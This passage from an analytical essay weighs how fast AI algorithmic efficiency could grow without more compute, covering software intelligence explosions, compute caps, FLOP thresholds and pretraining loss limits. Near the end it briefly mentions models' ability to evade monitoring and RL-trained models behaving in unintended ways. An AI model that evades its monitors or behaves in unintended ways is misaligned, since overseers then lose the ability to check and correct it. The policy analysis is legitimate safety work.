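where g is the growth rate of efficiency when compute stops growing. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has improved about 3.5-fold a year, which makes g about 1.25, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. If we also assume that doubling experiment compute doubles the pace of research, β is about 1.05. Efficiency would then improve 2.2-fold in the first year but only about sevenfold in five years, compared with more than 500-fold on the old trend. With their value of 0.45 for γ, the time horizon would grow about 2.4-fold in those five years instead of roughly 380-fold.

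So progress would continue in this model, but much more slowly. Including human researchers in the model changes the result only a little. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that OpenAI's staff would keep growing 1.6-fold a year, and found that halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent rather than 50 per cent. By the same formula, stopping compute growth would slow it by about 90 per cent, and the time horizon would eventually double about every six years.

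AI systems could affect whether progress continues without compute growth much more than extra staff could. If AI does the research, better methods let the same chips do more of it, so research labour could grow quickly with no new hardware.

### Could AI research accelerate on fixed hardware?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that this feedback could lead to extremely fast progress. In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI methods at an accelerating rate without any additional hardware. Whether this happens depends largely on a number called r:

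r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Suppose a new method doubles efficiency, so the same chips can do twice as much research. If r is 1, doubling the research input leads to another doubling of efficiency, and the pace stays constant. In a simple version of the model, where twice the input makes research twice as fast, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5. With an r of 0.5, progress therefore keeps slowing and the explosion does not last.

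Estimates of r vary a lot. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, with labour accounting for about two-thirds of research input and experiment compute for the rest. If only labour can grow, the effective value falls to about 0.64, well below the threshold. This assumes that doubling efficiency only doubles labour, but more efficient methods can also make AI researchers smarter, which would raise the value. Davidson once put the median estimate at about 3, then lowered it to allow for fixed hardware.

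The usual objection is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest arguments against such an explosion. A million AI researchers might have plenty of ideas but have to wait for chips to test them.

Recent experience is some evidence against the strictest version of this objection. Davidson (2026) says in *Updates from METR report* that additional labour has already made progress about twice as fast, even though compute growth hasn't accelerated. That counts against Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that labour doesn't matter. But compute was still growing then, and Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to additional experiment compute. Davidson agrees that compute could become a bottleneck later and thinks an explosion "still could go either way".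 Even without an explosion, he expects progress to become two to three times as fast once AI fully automates the research.

### Do scale-dependent methods inflate r?

If a method's advantage grows with compute, researchers limited to fixed hardware may achieve smaller efficiency gains than in the past. A reader of *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary from Gundlach and colleagues' research group, concluded for this reason that a software-only explosion was unlikely or would at least be quite slow.

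Davidson gives an example, with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as dense ones at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. Anyone who measured the benefit only after training runs had grown would use the fourfold figure, and their estimate of r would be too high for a world with fixed compute.

The size of the error depends on how much compute grew between the two measurements. Forethought, using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every seven months in the first case and about every 13 months in the second, so r would be about half as large at constant compute. Most of the 155-fold gain came from a single change, the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

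Davidson replies that the error is much smaller over the short periods that AI companies probably use. To remove what remains of it, a company could train a model with the new methods at the old budget. Davidson's example, again with invented numbers, has a budget of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026:

| Model using 2026 methods | Compute used (FLOP) | Compute 2025 methods would need to match it (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
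|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at the 2026 budget | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3-fold |
| Trained at the 2025 budget | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5-fold |

The corrected gain is about 24 per cent smaller on a log scale, so r falls by the same proportion. Davidson considers an effect of this size to be small, but it would matter if r were close to the threshold, because an initial estimate of 1.2 would drop to about 0.9. The real correction could be larger or smaller, and only the companies have the data to calculate it.

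Retraining at the old budget also can't show whether researchers would have found the new methods without larger computers. Davidson suggested in the earlier estimate that researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware. If so, they would run out of easy improvements sooner once the hardware stopped changing, and even the corrected r would be too high.

Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. If larger budgets make new kinds of method possible, past research is a poor guide to what AI researchers could find on much larger computers. An explosion that began when training runs had reached 10^32 FLOP could draw on methods that don't work at today's budgets.

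Progress from better data may also depend less on larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests most software progress might come from data quality. Patel and Han's gains came mostly from better data and didn't need larger training runs. However, people developed the recipes and text collections behind those gains while the field's total compute was growing, so we don't know how many they would have produced without that growth.

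### How long would a cap hold?

These questions matter for any law or treaty that limits training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposed treaty that Forethought discusses, would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. According to the proposal, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so developers could build increasingly capable systems without exceeding the cap. It would therefore also ban research on better algorithms, though it describes such bans as "controversial and normally a bad idea".

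If much of the threefold improvement depends on larger training runs, the cap will hold for longer and the research ban is less necessary. GPT-6 Astra used about 940 times the proposed limit. We can estimate how long it would take before a developer could match it with 10^24 FLOP:

| Efficiency gain per year | Basis | Years to match GPT-6 Astra under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | The proposed treaty's figure | 6 |
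| 1.9-fold | Doubling every 13 months at a fixed small budget | 11 |
| 1.24-fold | Patel and Han's gain from model recipes alone (3.7-fold in six years) | About 30 |

The two slower rates come from experiments at or below 10^19 FLOP and may not apply at 10^24. Distillation from existing models could also make the wait much shorter.

A cap on individual training runs is much weaker than a freeze on compute, because developers could keep buying chips and use them for inference or for more experiments below the limit. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, stopping the growth of training compute while experiment compute grows as before would slow the time horizon's growth by only about half. The model assumes that an efficiency gain is equally useful at every compute budget. If gains are more useful at larger budgets, the slowdown would be larger.

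By contrast, Forethought concludes that if the important methods depend on scale, restricting research while compute grows would probably only delay their discovery, because larger experiments will make them increasingly obvious. The AI 2040 plan, for example, would slow algorithmic progress but let training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, which is close to the recent growth rate.

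### Legal thresholds

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", rather than to forbid larger training runs. Efficiency gains weaken such a threshold because models below it keep improving. DeepSeek's R1 was trained with less than half the threshold compute, yet it scored about as well as Grok 3, which used 35 times the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

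Growing compute causes the opposite problem, because more models exceed a fixed compute threshold over time. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its alternative scenarios for 2030 ranged from 61 to 528 models. It concluded that regulators would have to either deal with many models or raise the threshold.

If efficiency triples every year, regulators would have to cut the compute threshold by two-thirds each year to keep covering models of the same capability. To cover only the largest models, they would have to raise it about fivefold a year, so they can't do both with one threshold. Scale-dependent gains make it easier to keep covering the same capability, but don't affect how fast the threshold must rise to cover only the largest models.

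### Limits based on loss

A limit on pretraining loss would avoid some of these difficulties, because loss reflects both compute and efficiency. If a better method lets a developer reach the limit with a tenth of the compute, it still has to stop there. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who is unsure that loss is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

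When he published OpenAI's loss curve, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is developing a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. At the 2026 rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

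Comparing different companies' models would require a common measure. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models seem closer to the limit. Measuring bits per byte on a shared set of private texts would mostly solve this problem.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't capture improvements from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. A company could also change its training in ways that raise the loss without making the model weaker, at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). Finally, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models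 behaving in unintended ways. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

If about half of progress comes from outside pretraining, as Ivanov found for open-weight models, a loss limit might at most halve the rate of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because companies facing a limit would probably put more effort into later training. But it could be larger, because gains from later training might run out without better base models.

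Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer than loss to the dangers people want to prevent, but harder to measure.

Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit but consider it weaker than some alternatives. They think current base models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They also worry that companies would keep finding better pretraining methods that they couldn't fully use until the limit ended. If efficiency tripled every year, a two-year limit would leave companies with a ninefold gain to apply as soon as someone lifted or broke it, plus any chips they had added. Others could steal the unused methods in the meantime.

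Under a compute cap, developers can apply each new method right away, so they don't build up the stockpile of unused methods that a loss limit creates, but capability can keep rising. Larsen and colleagues would combine the loss limit with restrictions on pretraining research. Regulators would then have to monitor research as well as training runs, which is much harder than counting chips.
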